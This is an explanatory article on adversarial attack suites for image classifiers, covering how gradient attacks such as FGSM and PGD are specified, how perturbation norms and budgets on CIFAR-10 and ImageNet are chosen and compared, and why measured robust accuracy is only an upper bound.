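# Adversarial attack suites: how attacks are specified, combined and reported

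## What an attack suite is and what it measures

An adversarial attack suite is a fixed set of procedures for testing how easily small, deliberate changes to an input make a classifier err. A researcher runs every attack in the suite on the same test images, under a stated limit on how far each image may change. The share of images that the model still classifies correctly is its robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, that were trained to withstand such attacks on small photographs. The most robust of them classifies 93.6% of the photographs correctly when they are unaltered and 75.28% under attack. The second figure means little without a description of the attacks, because a weaker set would have produced a higher one. It is also an average, so it can hide a class that fails far more often than the rest.

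Most test images come from two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains colour images, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as cat, truck and aeroplane. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 much narrower classes, and researchers usually test on its 50,000 validation images or a sample of them.

### Gradients and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns one number for each of C classes. The image is a list of d numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). The outputs f₁(x), …, f_C(x) are raw scores called logits, which can be any real numbers. The model predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

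A loss function L(x, y) measures how badly the scores fit the correct class y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. A model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. In training, an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. This gradient is a list of d numbers, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Computing all d numbers takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Changing every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss moves the image towards being misclassified.

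Now let y be the correct class of x, and let δ be the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds. The changed image x + δ is an adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

- argmax_c f_c(x + δ) ≠ y, so the model predicts a wrong class;
- ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, so the size of the perturbation, measured in a stated norm, stays within the allowed perturbation size ε;
- x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d, so every pixel value stays between 0 and 1.

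Without the condition on pixel values, an attack could count as successful even if it used brightness values such as −0.02 or 1.03, which no ordinary image can contain. The condition also limits how far some pixels can change. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, a pixel value of 0.99 can fall by the full 0.031 but rise by only 0.01.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) use essentially this definition, but apply it only to images that the model classifies correctly before the attack. This requirement varies from paper to paper, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. It does not affect robust accuracy, since an image that the model misclassifies unaltered counts as wrong either way, but it does change the denominator of an attack success rate. In *Adversarial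 examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) use "adversarial" more loosely, for every image that an attack produces, whether or not the model misclassifies it.

The definition also assumes that ε is too small to change the image's true class, as judged by people. If a perturbation turned a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the answer "dog" would be correct.

Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits. The digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of only about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a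 failure that occurs once in a billion.

### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute the gradient ∇ₓL. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, either all the class scores or just the predicted label, and often has a limited number of queries. White-box access is the default in robustness testing. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a designer should never count on the method staying secret. A model that truly resists a fully informed attacker also resists one who knows less, but the reverse isn't guaranteed. Suites often include a black-box attack as well, because white-box attacks can fail on models whose gradients are misleading.

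An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack pushes the image towards one chosen class t, so its goal is argmax_c f_c(x + δ) = t. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another, so Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the model gave the lowest probability. A set of targeted runs, one for each wrong class, sometimes succeeds on an image where an untargeted run fails, even though the untargeted goal is easier to meet. Untargeted attacks often lower the score of the correct class, while targeted attacks often raise the score of another, so the two searches can end at different perturbations. A suite can also use targets only to steer the search. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) counts any misclassification that a targeted run produces, even if the model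 predicts a class other than t.

Many of the models that researchers test with these suites are products of adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

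The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the attacked images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used an early version to cut a digit classifier's error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. But they tested it with the same one-step attack they had used in training, so the result is little evidence of resistance to stronger attacks. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 in the L∞ norm, Bunzel puts the average drop at 7.59 percentage points compared with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related design.

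### The specification of an attack

Most gradient-based attacks with a fixed ε are versions of one loop. Starting from some δ₀, the attack repeats

δₖ₊₁ = Π( δₖ + α · u(∇ₓL(x + δₖ, y)) )

where u turns the gradient into a direction, α is the step size, and Π is a projection: it moves the result back to the nearest allowed perturbation whenever a step has gone too far. Anyone who wants to repeat the attack needs eight choices. The table sets them beside a label of a kind that results tables often carry, "FGSM, L2, ε = 0.5, 20 steps". FGSM stands for fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced.

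| Choice | What it settles | What the label gives |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | How to measure the size of δ | L2: the square root of the sum of the squared changes |
| ε | The largest size allowed | 0.5, for pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Loss | The quantity that the attack tries to raise | Nothing; cross-entropy is customary |
| Update rule | How the gradient becomes a step | "FGSM", which means the sign of the gradient |
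| Steps | The number of updates | 20 |
| Step size α | The length of each update | Nothing |
| Starting point | The original image, or a random point within the bound | Nothing |
| Restarts | The number of further runs from other starting points | Nothing; presumably none |

The label leaves four of the eight choices open. With a step size below 0.025, twenty steps from the original image cannot reach the edge of the permitted region, because 20 × 0.025 = 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, the first step lands on the edge. Two laboratories could therefore both follow the label and run attacks of quite different strength. Carlini and colleagues warn that such settings can change an attack's success rate by orders of magnitude, and ask researchers to report all of them and how they chose them. The number of steps determines most of the computation. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass,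 so twenty steps take 40 queries per image, and each restart adds another 40.

The update rule is where the label goes wrong. FGSM computes

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

and stops. It takes one gradient and one step, and the step uses up the whole budget at once, moving every pixel value by ε wherever the gradient is not zero. (Goodfellow and colleagues derived it as the best move under an L∞ bound if the loss were a linear function of the image.) There is nothing left to repeat. To iterate, an attacker has to add a step size smaller than ε and a rule for returning to the allowed region, and FGSM has neither. The result is a different algorithm with a different name. Kurakin and colleagues, who moved each pixel value by a small amount per step and clipped the image after every step, called theirs the basic iterative method. Other papers call it i-FGSM, and Mądry and colleagues write FGSM^k for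 the multi-step variant and describe it as essentially projected gradient descent (PGD). By Carlini and colleagues' account, the only real difference between the basic iterative method and PGD is PGD's random starting point.

The two attacks behave differently. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier, FGSM halved its accuracy at the smallest ε they tried, 2 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and then did hardly any better until ε passed 32. The basic iterative method made more effective adversarial images for every ε below 48. Carlini and colleagues add that FGSM was not designed as a strong test, and that many defences stop it almost completely while remaining open to other attacks. A reader who takes "FGSM" literally will therefore think the test was weaker than it was. The sign rule is also a poor fit for an L2 bound, because it changes every pixel value by the same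 amount, which suits a separate limit on each value. The label most likely means PGD under an L2 bound with 20 steps, and the other settings are unknown.

### Why the result is an upper bound

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Because the definition covers every allowed perturbation, the exact value is intractable to compute in general. For perturbations bounded in the usual norms, computing it is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. An attack checks only the perturbations that its search tries.

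A successful attack therefore proves more than a failed one. It produces an image that anyone can check by measuring δ and running the model once. A failed attack may have missed an existing adversarial example because of too few steps, an unlucky starting point or an unhelpful gradient. Measured robust accuracy counts the inputs with missed examples as robust, so it is always equal to or higher than the true value.

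Suppose a model classifies 940 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 420 of those. Its measured robust accuracy is 52%. A different attack, run on the remaining 520, succeeds on 30 more, and the figure drops to 49%. Further attacks can lower it but cannot raise it, and the experiment does not rule out a true value of zero. A high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and Scionis and colleagues note that the two cannot be distinguished from the score alone. This has been a problem in published work. Croce and Hein attacked more than 50 published classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, and in all but two cases found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported.

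A certificate proves that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction for a given input, so the share of inputs with certificates is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. This bound is often loose because, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains, a crude verifier fails to certify inputs that are in fact robust. The gap between this bound and the upper bound from attacks can be wide. For one text model in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), certificates and attacks together establish only that robust accuracy is between 0% and about 50%.

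### From single attacks to standard suites

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) already included most parts of the modern specification in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first published in 2013. Their attacker changes a malicious file so that a detector classifies it as harmless. The attack lowers the detector's score by gradient descent with a fixed step size, and projects the result back whenever it exceeds a maximum distance from the original. They raised that distance to simulate more dangerous attackers, and compared an attacker with perfect knowledge against one who had to train a substitute model on similar data. They tested the attack on handwritten digits and malware in PDF files.

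Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", fixed the error they wanted and searched for the nearest image that produced it, rather than searching for an error within a fixed distance. They measured distance in the L2 norm and kept pixel values in [0, 1]. For every sample on every network they studied, they found such images, barely distinguishable from the originals. Their optimiser was too slow for large experiments. FGSM removed that obstacle a year later, but its search was much cruder.

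Stronger attacks followed, including the basic iterative method in 2016. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner built separate attacks for the L0, L2 and L∞ norms and used them against defensive distillation, which earlier attacks had failed to break. Mądry and colleagues then restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and already called their attacks a "test suite". Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack they ran.

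The conjecture proved too optimistic as a guide to testing. PGD's results depend on its settings, and Croce and Hein traced many of its failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Each research group also chose and tuned its own attacks, often against its own defence. Carlini and colleagues responded in 2019 with a checklist of common mistakes, but Croce and Hein found that evaluations could be poor even when researchers tried to follow it. They proposed AutoAttack, which fixes the attacks and their settings in advance, as a minimum test for any new defence. Croce and colleagues made it the standard evaluation for RobustBench, which also records lower figures when somebody finds a better attack.

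## Norms and perturbation sizes

AutoAttack fixes its attacks and their settings in advance, but the user still has to choose a norm and a perturbation size ε. Together these determine which perturbations the attacker may use. The allowed perturbations form a set called a ball, whose shape depends on the norm. For an image with only two pixel values, the L2 ball is a disc, the L∞ ball is a square, and the L1 ball is a square standing on one corner.

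### Four measures of size

Attack suites use four norms:

- L0 is the number of values that change at all.
- L1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes, Σ|δᵢ|.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(Σδᵢ²).
- L∞ is the size of the largest single change, max|δᵢ|.

L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change does not double the count, but it is still called one. On colour images, some attacks use L0 to count individual colour values and others use it to count whole pixels, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change adds three or one to the total, respectively.

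An L0 bound limits how many values change but not how far, so the attacker can turn a few pixels from black to white but must leave the rest alone. An L∞ bound lets every value in the image change, but none by more than ε, and the result is typically a faint texture over the whole picture. L1 and L2 lie in between. Under L1, one change of 0.5 uses as much of the budget as fifty changes of 0.01. Under L2, it uses as much as 2,500 of them because each change is squared, so an L2 attacker has more reason to spread the perturbation out. Scionis and colleagues group L0 and L1 as sparse norms and L2 and L∞ as dense ones, and warn that a model that resists dense perturbations may be much weaker against sparse ones.

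The limits on pixel values, 0 and 1, partly determine how sparse an L1 attack is. If the loss were linear in the image and there were no such limits, the best L1 perturbation would put the whole budget on the one value with the largest gradient. With ε = 12 the limits rule this out, because no value can change by more than 1. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) found that the best step for an image with random pixel values changes on the order of 2ε values on average. For ε = 12 that is about two dozen of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, nearly all of them pushed to 0 or 1.

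### Projection back into the ball

The projection step in the attack loop replaces a perturbation with the nearest allowed one, measured by L2 distance even when another norm defines the ball. For L∞, this means clipping each change to the range from −ε to ε. With ε = 8/255, a change of 11/255 shrinks to 8/255 and a change of −3/255 stays the same.

Under an L2 bound, if ‖δ‖₂ is greater than ε, the attack multiplies every change by ε/‖δ‖₂. With a bound of 0.5, for example, it multiplies a perturbation of size 0.8 by 0.625, so the pattern stays the same but becomes fainter.

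Enforcing an L1 limit takes more work. To bring the total size of the changes down to ε, the attack subtracts the same amount from the size of each change and sets to zero any change smaller than that amount. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, give the standard procedure, which sorts the changes by size to find the amount to subtract. For example, with ε = 1, changes of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1.9. Subtracting 0.3 from each leaves 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1.

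Every pixel value in the result must also stay between 0 and 1. Under L∞ this is easy, because both limits apply to each value separately, so clipping to one and then the other gives the nearest allowed image. Under L1 the values share one budget, and clipping after the projection can leave part of it unused. Suppose the first of the three values was 0.9 in the original image, so that it can rise by only 0.1, while the other two can rise much further. Clipping reduces the changes to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.5, only half the budget. Projecting onto both limits at once gives 0.1, 0.55 and 0.35, which uses the full budget.

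Croce and Hein found that two earlier L1 attacks, one by Maini and colleagues and one from Tramèr and Boneh's *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), project first and clip afterwards. They proved that this can keep the attack from reaching part of the permitted region, and that the exact projection takes essentially the same time to compute. Switching to the exact projection made the attacks stronger in almost every case they plotted. An L2 attack that rescales and then clips has the same weakness in principle, but the effect is most prominent for L1, where ε is much larger.

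The limits can also stall the search. An L1 attack that always changes the value with the largest gradient may keep choosing one that is already at 0 or 1 and cannot move further. The attacks by Tramèr and Boneh and by Maini and colleagues both exclude such values when picking the next step.

### Errors of scale

Interpreting a value of ε requires knowing the pixel scale. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit classifier with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their CIFAR-10 classifier with ε = 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The CIFAR-10 bound is much tighter, since 0.3 on the first scale equals 76.5 on the second.

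Applying ε to the wrong pixel scale invalidates a test. With ε = 8 on images scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker can replace the picture with any other picture, and every model fails. With ε = 8/255 on images scaled from 0 to 255, the largest change is about 3% of one brightness level, and almost any model looks robust. The second error is more dangerous because it produces the result that the designer of a defence hopes for. Changing the scale multiplies L1, L2 and L∞ sizes by the same factor and does not change L0 sizes.

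Normalisation can also cause an attack to apply ε on the wrong scale. Many classifiers subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation. If an attack works on the normalised values, its ε must be divided by the same standard deviation. Otherwise, with a standard deviation of 0.25, an intended change of 8/255 changes the original picture by only 2/255. The pixel limits change too. If the mean is 0.5, the range from 0 to 1 becomes −2 to 2, and an attack that still clips at 0 and 1 excludes most legitimate images. When the three channels have different standard deviations, an L2 ball around the normalised values becomes an ellipsoid in the original pixel space, because the same normalised change alters some colours more than others. The simplest remedy is to make normalisation the first layer of the model, so that the attack only handles values between 0 and 1.

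Rounding the perturbation size does less harm. The usual 8/255 is 0.03137, but Maini and colleagues used 0.03, and *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) used 0.031. These are 7.65 and 7.9 brightness levels instead of 8, so both tests are slightly weaker than the usual one, which matters only if two models' scores are very close.

### The reference sizes and their origin

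Scionis and colleagues use the following reference sizes, for pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Images | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.5 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 40 | 3.0 | 4/255 |

L0 has no comparable standard. The L∞ figure for CIFAR-10 goes back at least to Mądry and colleagues in 2017. They wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture what people perceive as similar. They chose the L∞ ball as a natural option that others had already studied, and left fuller notions of similarity to later research. They justify using the ball in general but don't argue for a size of 8.

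The origin of the L1 bound is less well documented. Tramèr and Boneh trained and tested CIFAR-10 models with an L1 bound of 2000/255, about 7.84, and an L∞ bound of 4/255, half the present standard. Later the same year, Maini and colleagues used 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 0.03 for L∞, and Croce and Hein adopted the L1 bound of 12 from them. Maini and colleagues do not derive this value. They mention an earlier study of handwritten digits with an L0 bound of 12, but their own L1 bound for digits was 10, so a connection would be a guess.

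Croce and colleagues turned some of these habits into rules when they set up RobustBench. Its leaderboards fix 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They took these thresholds from the literature, assuming that a perturbation within them should never change the true label. In 2025, Melis, Scionis and colleagues called 8/255 and 0.5 the standard budgets in *Less Is More?*. The ImageNet sizes of 40 and 3.0 are less well established. RobustBench began with no L1 or L2 leaderboard for ImageNet, and *Less Is More?* gives both values without saying where they come from.

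All of these numbers are conventions. Their main merit is that many models have results at the same ε, which makes the models easier to compare. However, the order of two models can change at another ε.

### Why sizes in different norms are not comparable

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. If every value changes by the same amount a, the L2 size is √d · a, and √3,072 is about 55.4. An L∞ bound of 8/255 therefore permits an L2 size of up to 55.4 × 8/255 = 1.74, more than three times the L2 reference size of 0.5. An L2 size of 0.5 spread evenly changes each value by 0.5/55.4 = 0.009, or about 2.3/255.

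It would be wrong to conclude that the L∞ test is simply the harder one. An L2 attacker doesn't have to spread the budget evenly. The whole 0.5 can go on a single value, which then changes by 127.5/255, sixteen times the L∞ limit. Or it can change 254 of the 3,072 values by 8/255 each. Each ball contains perturbations that the other excludes, as the sizes of five perturbations show:

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
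|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Twelve values by 1 | 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |
| Every value by 2.3/255 | 3,072 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.009 |
| Every value by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Every value by 1/256 | 3,072 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.004 |

Each row is exactly at the reference limit in at least one norm. Only the last row, a change of about one brightness level everywhere, stays within all three limits. The first row exceeds the L∞ limit, the second exceeds L2 and L∞, the third exceeds L1, and the fourth exceeds L1 and L2.

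A test with a larger ε is not necessarily harder than one with a smaller ε under a different norm. A CIFAR-10 model that Maini and colleagues trained against L∞ perturbations kept 50.7% accuracy under L∞ attacks with ε = 0.03, 57.3% under L2 attacks with ε = 0.5, and 16.0% under L1 attacks with ε = 12. Another model, trained against L2 perturbations, had its lowest accuracy, 28.3%, under the L∞ attacks, which had the smallest ε.

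The same number also means different things on different datasets. ImageNet classifiers commonly take images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values, and √150,528 is about 388. The L2 reference size of 3.0 is six times the 0.5 for CIFAR-10, but spread evenly it changes each value by only 2.0/255, slightly less than on CIFAR-10. An L∞ bound of 4/255 allows an L2 size of up to 6.1. The L1 size of 40, spread evenly, changes each value by 0.07 of a brightness level. Saving the picture in an ordinary image file with 256 levels would erase so small a change, so an attacker can use the L1 allowance only by concentrating it on fewer values.

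Doubling an image's width and height while keeping the same change at every point doubles the perturbation's L2 size, quadruples its L1 size, and leaves its L∞ size unchanged. The same L2 bound is therefore not quite the same test for two ImageNet models with different input resolutions.

### Visibility

Researchers often describe perturbations of the reference sizes as imperceptible. The evidence for that is mixed, even for 8/255.

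*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) gives an early estimate of when perturbations become visible, based on a series of example images with growing perturbations. Perturbations made with the sign of the gradient became visible at an L∞ size of about 15 on the scale from 0 to 255, while those made with the optimiser BFGS became visible at about 100. The average change per pixel at these points was about 15 in both cases. L∞ size, the maximum change over all pixels, is evidently a poor guide to visibility when attacks distribute their changes differently.

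Later studies tested whether people could see the perturbations. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared 31 original pictures with altered versions side by side, scoring each pair 1 for no visible difference, 2 for a visible difference that wasn't annoying, and 3 for an annoying one. The average score was below 2 for every ε up to 8 (out of 255) and above 2.5 for 16 and 32. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) measured how often people notice that an image has been altered. Their subjects almost always missed the smallest perturbations but noticed larger ones, from 4/255 to 8/255, with some consistency. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that robustness at small ε deserves more weight than it usually gets.

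On this evidence, perturbations of the standard L∞ size for CIFAR-10 are mild but visible. They still meet RobustBench's criterion that the true label should stay the same, since a slightly grainy picture of a truck still shows a truck. Much larger bounds fail that criterion. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniform grey. They dismiss an earlier claim of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 for this reason.

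A better choice of ε would not solve the whole problem, because no norm ranks changes to an image as people do. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation or shift, which people hardly notice but which can have a very large norm. If a CIFAR-10 image has a black left half and a white right half, moving the boundary one pixel to the right turns a column of 32 pixels from white to black, so 96 values change by 1. The L1 size is 96, the L2 size is 9.8 and the L∞ size is 1, which are 8, 20 and 32 times the reference sizes. A perturbation with a small norm can also greatly change what people see.

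*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) used a behavioural study to test whether pixel p-norms match human perception, and concluded that none of them, from L0 to L∞, does. It also surveyed 32 papers to find out why researchers use these norms. Of the 27 that used them, each with over 100 citations, half did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match perception. The rest gave no justification.

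An alternative is to measure distance with a neural network. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) used LPIPS, which feeds both images through a network and compares its internal activations. They asked people online to judge seven types of adversarial perturbation at several sizes each, and LPIPS agreed well with the judgements across all seven. The 2019 study had reached the opposite conclusion about a distance of this general kind, perhaps partly because it tested only small changes. Given this disagreement, there is no obvious replacement for the norms.

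LPIPS also lacks much of the convenience of norms. The bound depends on which network measures the distance, so Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish attacks that measure it with the target model from attacks that use a separate one. Clipping and rescaling can't find the nearest allowed image, which has no simple formula, so their projected attack has to approximate it.

### Norm bounds and real attackers

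Another objection is that real attackers do not work under norm bounds. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past an automatic filter can crop it, add a border or choose a different picture, and has no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of an original. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that the standard rules are hard to connect with what real adversaries can do. It argues that raising ε would not solve the problem, because some images at a given distance from an original look obviously different from it, while others at the same distance take people a long time to tell apart from it. It also questions whether a motivated attacker would bother with small perturbations when other attacks need no machine learning. It criticises papers that justify their defences on security grounds for only occasionally mentioning a real-world example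 and almost never discussing one at length.

A year earlier, Mądry and colleagues had given the main reason for accepting a simplified attacker. Unless researchers state precisely what the attacker may do, they can only claim that a defence resists the attacks somebody has tried. Specifying the set of allowed perturbations makes the claim definite, and one counterexample then refutes it. Norm balls are convenient because any laboratory can quickly check whether a perturbation lies inside one, and different laboratories will get the same answer.

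Croce and colleagues concede part of the objection. They call robustness to small perturbations "necessary but not sufficient", and add that norm-bounded robustness has proved useful outside security, for instance in transfer learning and in making models easier to interpret. "Not sufficient" is hard to dispute, since changes of colour or position can fall far outside every norm ball in use. "Necessary" holds only for an attacker who can make small, precise changes to the input. Someone who uploads a digital file can do this, but someone who holds a printed sign up to a camera has much less control over individual pixel values. A norm-bounded result therefore needs a further argument about the attacker to support a security claim, but not to describe how a classifier behaves close to its test images. Even the 2018 critique leaves room for research on norm-bounded attacks with aims other than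 security.

Discrete inputs such as text need other units, because a word cannot be changed by a fraction such as 8/255. Attackers are instead limited to a set number of character or word edits, or a set number of queries to the model.

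## From one gradient step to iterated steps under an L2 bound

For images, where a pixel value can change by any fraction, the choice of norm determines both how large a perturbation can be and which single step raises the loss fastest.

### The best single step under each norm

If the loss L is nearly linear around the original image, a small perturbation δ changes it by about g · δ, where g is the gradient ∇ₓL at that image. This dot product multiplies each gradient value by the change in the same pixel value and adds up the results. The attacker wants to make g · δ as large as possible while keeping ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

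Under L∞, each pixel value can change by up to ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the sign of gᵢ and magnitude ε. The best step is therefore ε · sign(g), which is FGSM, and the predicted gain in loss is ε‖g‖₁.

Under an L2 bound, the values of δ share one budget. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits g · δ to ‖g‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂, and δ reaches that limit only if it points in the same direction as g. The best step is therefore the gradient rescaled to length ε. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) lists this step among one-step attacks as "fast grad. L2".

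Under L1, the whole budget goes on the one value where |gᵢ| is largest.

For the gradient g = (3, −4, 0) and ε = 0.5, the three rules give:

| Norm | Best step | δ | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | ε · sign(g) | (0.5, −0.5, 0) | 0.5 × (3 + 4) = 3.5 |
| L2 | ε · g / ‖g‖₂ | (0.3, −0.4, 0) | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| L1 | ε on the value with the largest gradient, with its sign | (0, −0.5, 0) | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 |

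The gains fall from row to row because the balls get smaller. For the same ε, the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball, which lies inside the L∞ ball.

The L2 form of FGSM thus does not take the sign of the gradient. An attacker who takes the sign anyway and shortens the step to an L2 length of 0.5 moves to (0.354, −0.354, 0), for a predicted gain of 2.47 instead of 2.5. The difference is small because the nonzero gradient values have similar magnitudes, 3 and 4. In general, if no gradient value is zero, the shortened sign step achieves a fraction ‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂) of the best gain. For an image with 3,072 values, this is about 80% if the gradient values follow a bell curve around zero, and about 50% if one is a hundred times as large as each of the others.

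All of these gains are predictions from a linear approximation. For logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, the sign step is the worst perturbation in the L∞ ball, because the loss always rises with the same weighted sum of pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out that deep networks have no such guarantee unless the gradient is constant throughout the ball. If the gradient changes direction along the way, a single step can miss the worst perturbation.

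### A case where one step fails

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, and let x₁ and x₂ be the changes to them. Suppose also that the model errs when L = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ exceeds 1.5. The attack starts at (0, 0) with an L2 bound of 1, and we ignore the limits on pixel values.

The gradient of L is (1 + 2x₂, 2x₁). At the start it equals (1, 0), so changing x₂ seems to have no effect on L. A single gradient step of length 1 goes to (1, 0), where L is 1.0, and the attack fails.

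With steps of length 0.5, the attack computes a new gradient at each point it reaches:

| Step | Gradient before the step | New point | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.46 |
| 3 | (1.71, 1.71) | (1.207, 0.707), then (0.863, 0.505) after projection | 1.74 |

The third step ends 1.40 from the start, outside the disc, so the projection divides both changes by 1.40. The projected point still has a loss well above 1.5. A fourth step would raise L to 1.755. The highest value of L inside the disc is about 1.76, at (0.805, 0.593).

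The attack succeeds because it computes a second gradient at (0.5, 0), where x₁ is positive and raising x₂ therefore helps. The gradient at (0, 0) lacks this information. The length of the first step was not really the problem, since adding a second step of length 1 from (1, 0) gives 1.75 after projection.

### The iterated attack

In full, the attack for an L2 bound is:

```
inputs: image x with class y, bound ε, step size α,
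        number of steps K, number of runs R

repeat R times:
    δ ← random point in the L2 ball of radius ε    (or 0)
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    repeat K times:
        g ← gradient of L(x + δ, y) with respect to the image
        δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂                       (step)
        if ‖δ‖₂ > ε: δ ← δ · ε / ‖δ‖₂              (projection)
        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x                  (valid pixels)
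        if the model misclassifies x + δ: stop and return x + δ
report failure
```

An L∞ version uses the step α · sign(g) and the L∞ projection. Because the original image is valid, clipping to valid pixel values never increases the change to any pixel, so δ stays inside the ball. Some implementations test only the last point of each run, so they can miss an adversarial example that appeared earlier.

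The L∞ version that starts from the original image is called the basic iterative method. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one brightness level per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. They measured ε on the scale from 0 to 255, so ε = 8 means ten steps. They chose this rule by rough judgement, to let the attack reach the edge of the ball with a manageable amount of computation. The method is not random, so running it twice gives the same result.

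Mądry and colleagues started projected gradient descent (PGD) from a random point, so each run can follow a different path, which makes restarts useful. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" refers to the negative of the loss.) The name PGD does not always imply a random start. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) writes out a PGD attack in which δ is set to zero "or randomly initialized". Papers usually add the number of steps to the name, so PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps.

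### Step size, steps and restarts

Starting from the original image, K steps of size α can reach the edge of the ball only if K × α ≥ ε, and K × α must be larger than ε if the path bends. In the two-pixel example, five steps of 0.1 end with L = 0.61, and the attack fails. It would fail whichever directions the steps took, because L never exceeds 0.65 within a distance of 0.5 from the start. Ten steps of 0.1 reach L = 1.65 and succeed, although they end just short of the edge because the path bends.

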